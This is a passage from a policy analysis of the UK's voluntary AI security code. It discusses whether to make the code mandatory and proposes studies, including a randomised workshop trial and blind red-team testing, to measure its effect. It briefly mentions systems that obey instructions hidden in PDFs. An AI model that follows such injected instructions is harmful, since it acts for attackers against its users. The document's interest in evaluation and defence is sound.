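The argument that a code helps prepare for a law is stronger. Companies can try out the provisions before anyone faces a fine, and officials can learn which ones are unclear or too expensive. But officials need evidence from developers to learn this, and so far they have mostly asked other people.

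A voluntary code mainly attracts organisations that were already careful, and nobody checks the rest. Security firms told DSIT that they lose more business to customers who decide to do nothing than to any rival. As with connected devices, buyers can't easily see which products are secure, and much of the harm from an attack may fall on other people.

Making the code mandatory would not solve all of this. Some people told DSIT's researchers that regulation works only if someone enforces it. A regulator would find it hard to fine a company under provision 2.2 without first deciding how much resistance to attack is enough. A rule for every Developer would also apply to hobbyists, who might stop publishing models or ignore the rule.

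Parliament could make only part of the AI code compulsory, as it did with the device code, where it made three of the 13 guidelines compulsory. It could start with duties to publish something, such as a vulnerability disclosure policy, and leave provisions that depend on words like "proportionate" voluntary until assessors have a method for judging them.

### A study that would answer the question

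Researchers would need to know what developers did before January 2025, what they did afterwards, and what similar developers did without the Code's influence. They could still reconstruct the earlier practices, because web archives hold old copies of company sites and model libraries keep dated histories of changes. A team could therefore check the same developers in January 2024, January 2025 and January 2027.

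They should start with practices that outsiders can see.

| Practice | What to look for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy (6.4) | A page that explains how to report a flaw in a model | Nobody may read the reports, so researchers should send a test enquiry |
| Hashes (8.1.2) | A hash on the developer's own site that matches the download | Hugging Face calculates hashes for large files itself, so these do not count |
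| Notices of security updates (10.2.2) | Dated announcements that explain what changed | A company with no notices may have had no updates |

A comparison group is harder to find. Developers in the EU are poor candidates because the AI Act may also change what they do. American companies that sell little in Europe would be better. If the share with a disclosure policy rose from 30% to 45% among British developers and from 30% to 40% among similar American ones, the Code could account for about five of the 15 percentage points. Even that estimate would be uncertain, because some American companies will have read the ETSI standard and some British ones will have acted for other reasons.

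The government could get a clearer answer by running an experiment. DSIT officials have promised training and workshops on the standard. If places were limited, the organisers could choose at random which developers to invite first, then compare them with the others a year later. Because the selection was random, a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the workshops.

The organisers would need about 360 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the usual level of statistical significance. DSIT already tracks around 3,700 AI firms, though not all of them will be Developers. If half of those invited stayed away, the average difference might shrink to five percentage points, and each group would need nearly 1,400 developers. The experiment would measure the effect of helping companies use the Code, which ministers can still decide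 to do, not the effect of publishing it.

A company can publish an excellent disclosure policy and still sell a system that follows any instruction hidden in a PDF. The researchers should therefore also ask some developers from each group to let independent testers attack their systems. The testers should not know which group a developer belongs to, and they should use new attacks that nobody could have trained a model to resist. If disclosure policies became more common but the attacks succeeded just as often, the workshops would have improved developers' published policies more than the security of their systems.

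There are too few frontier laboratories for statistics of this kind, but researchers could compare each company's security policies before and after January 2025 and ask its engineers why anything changed. The engineers' answers would be stronger evidence if they could produce a dated document, such as a plan that cites a provision of the Code as the reason for a new control.
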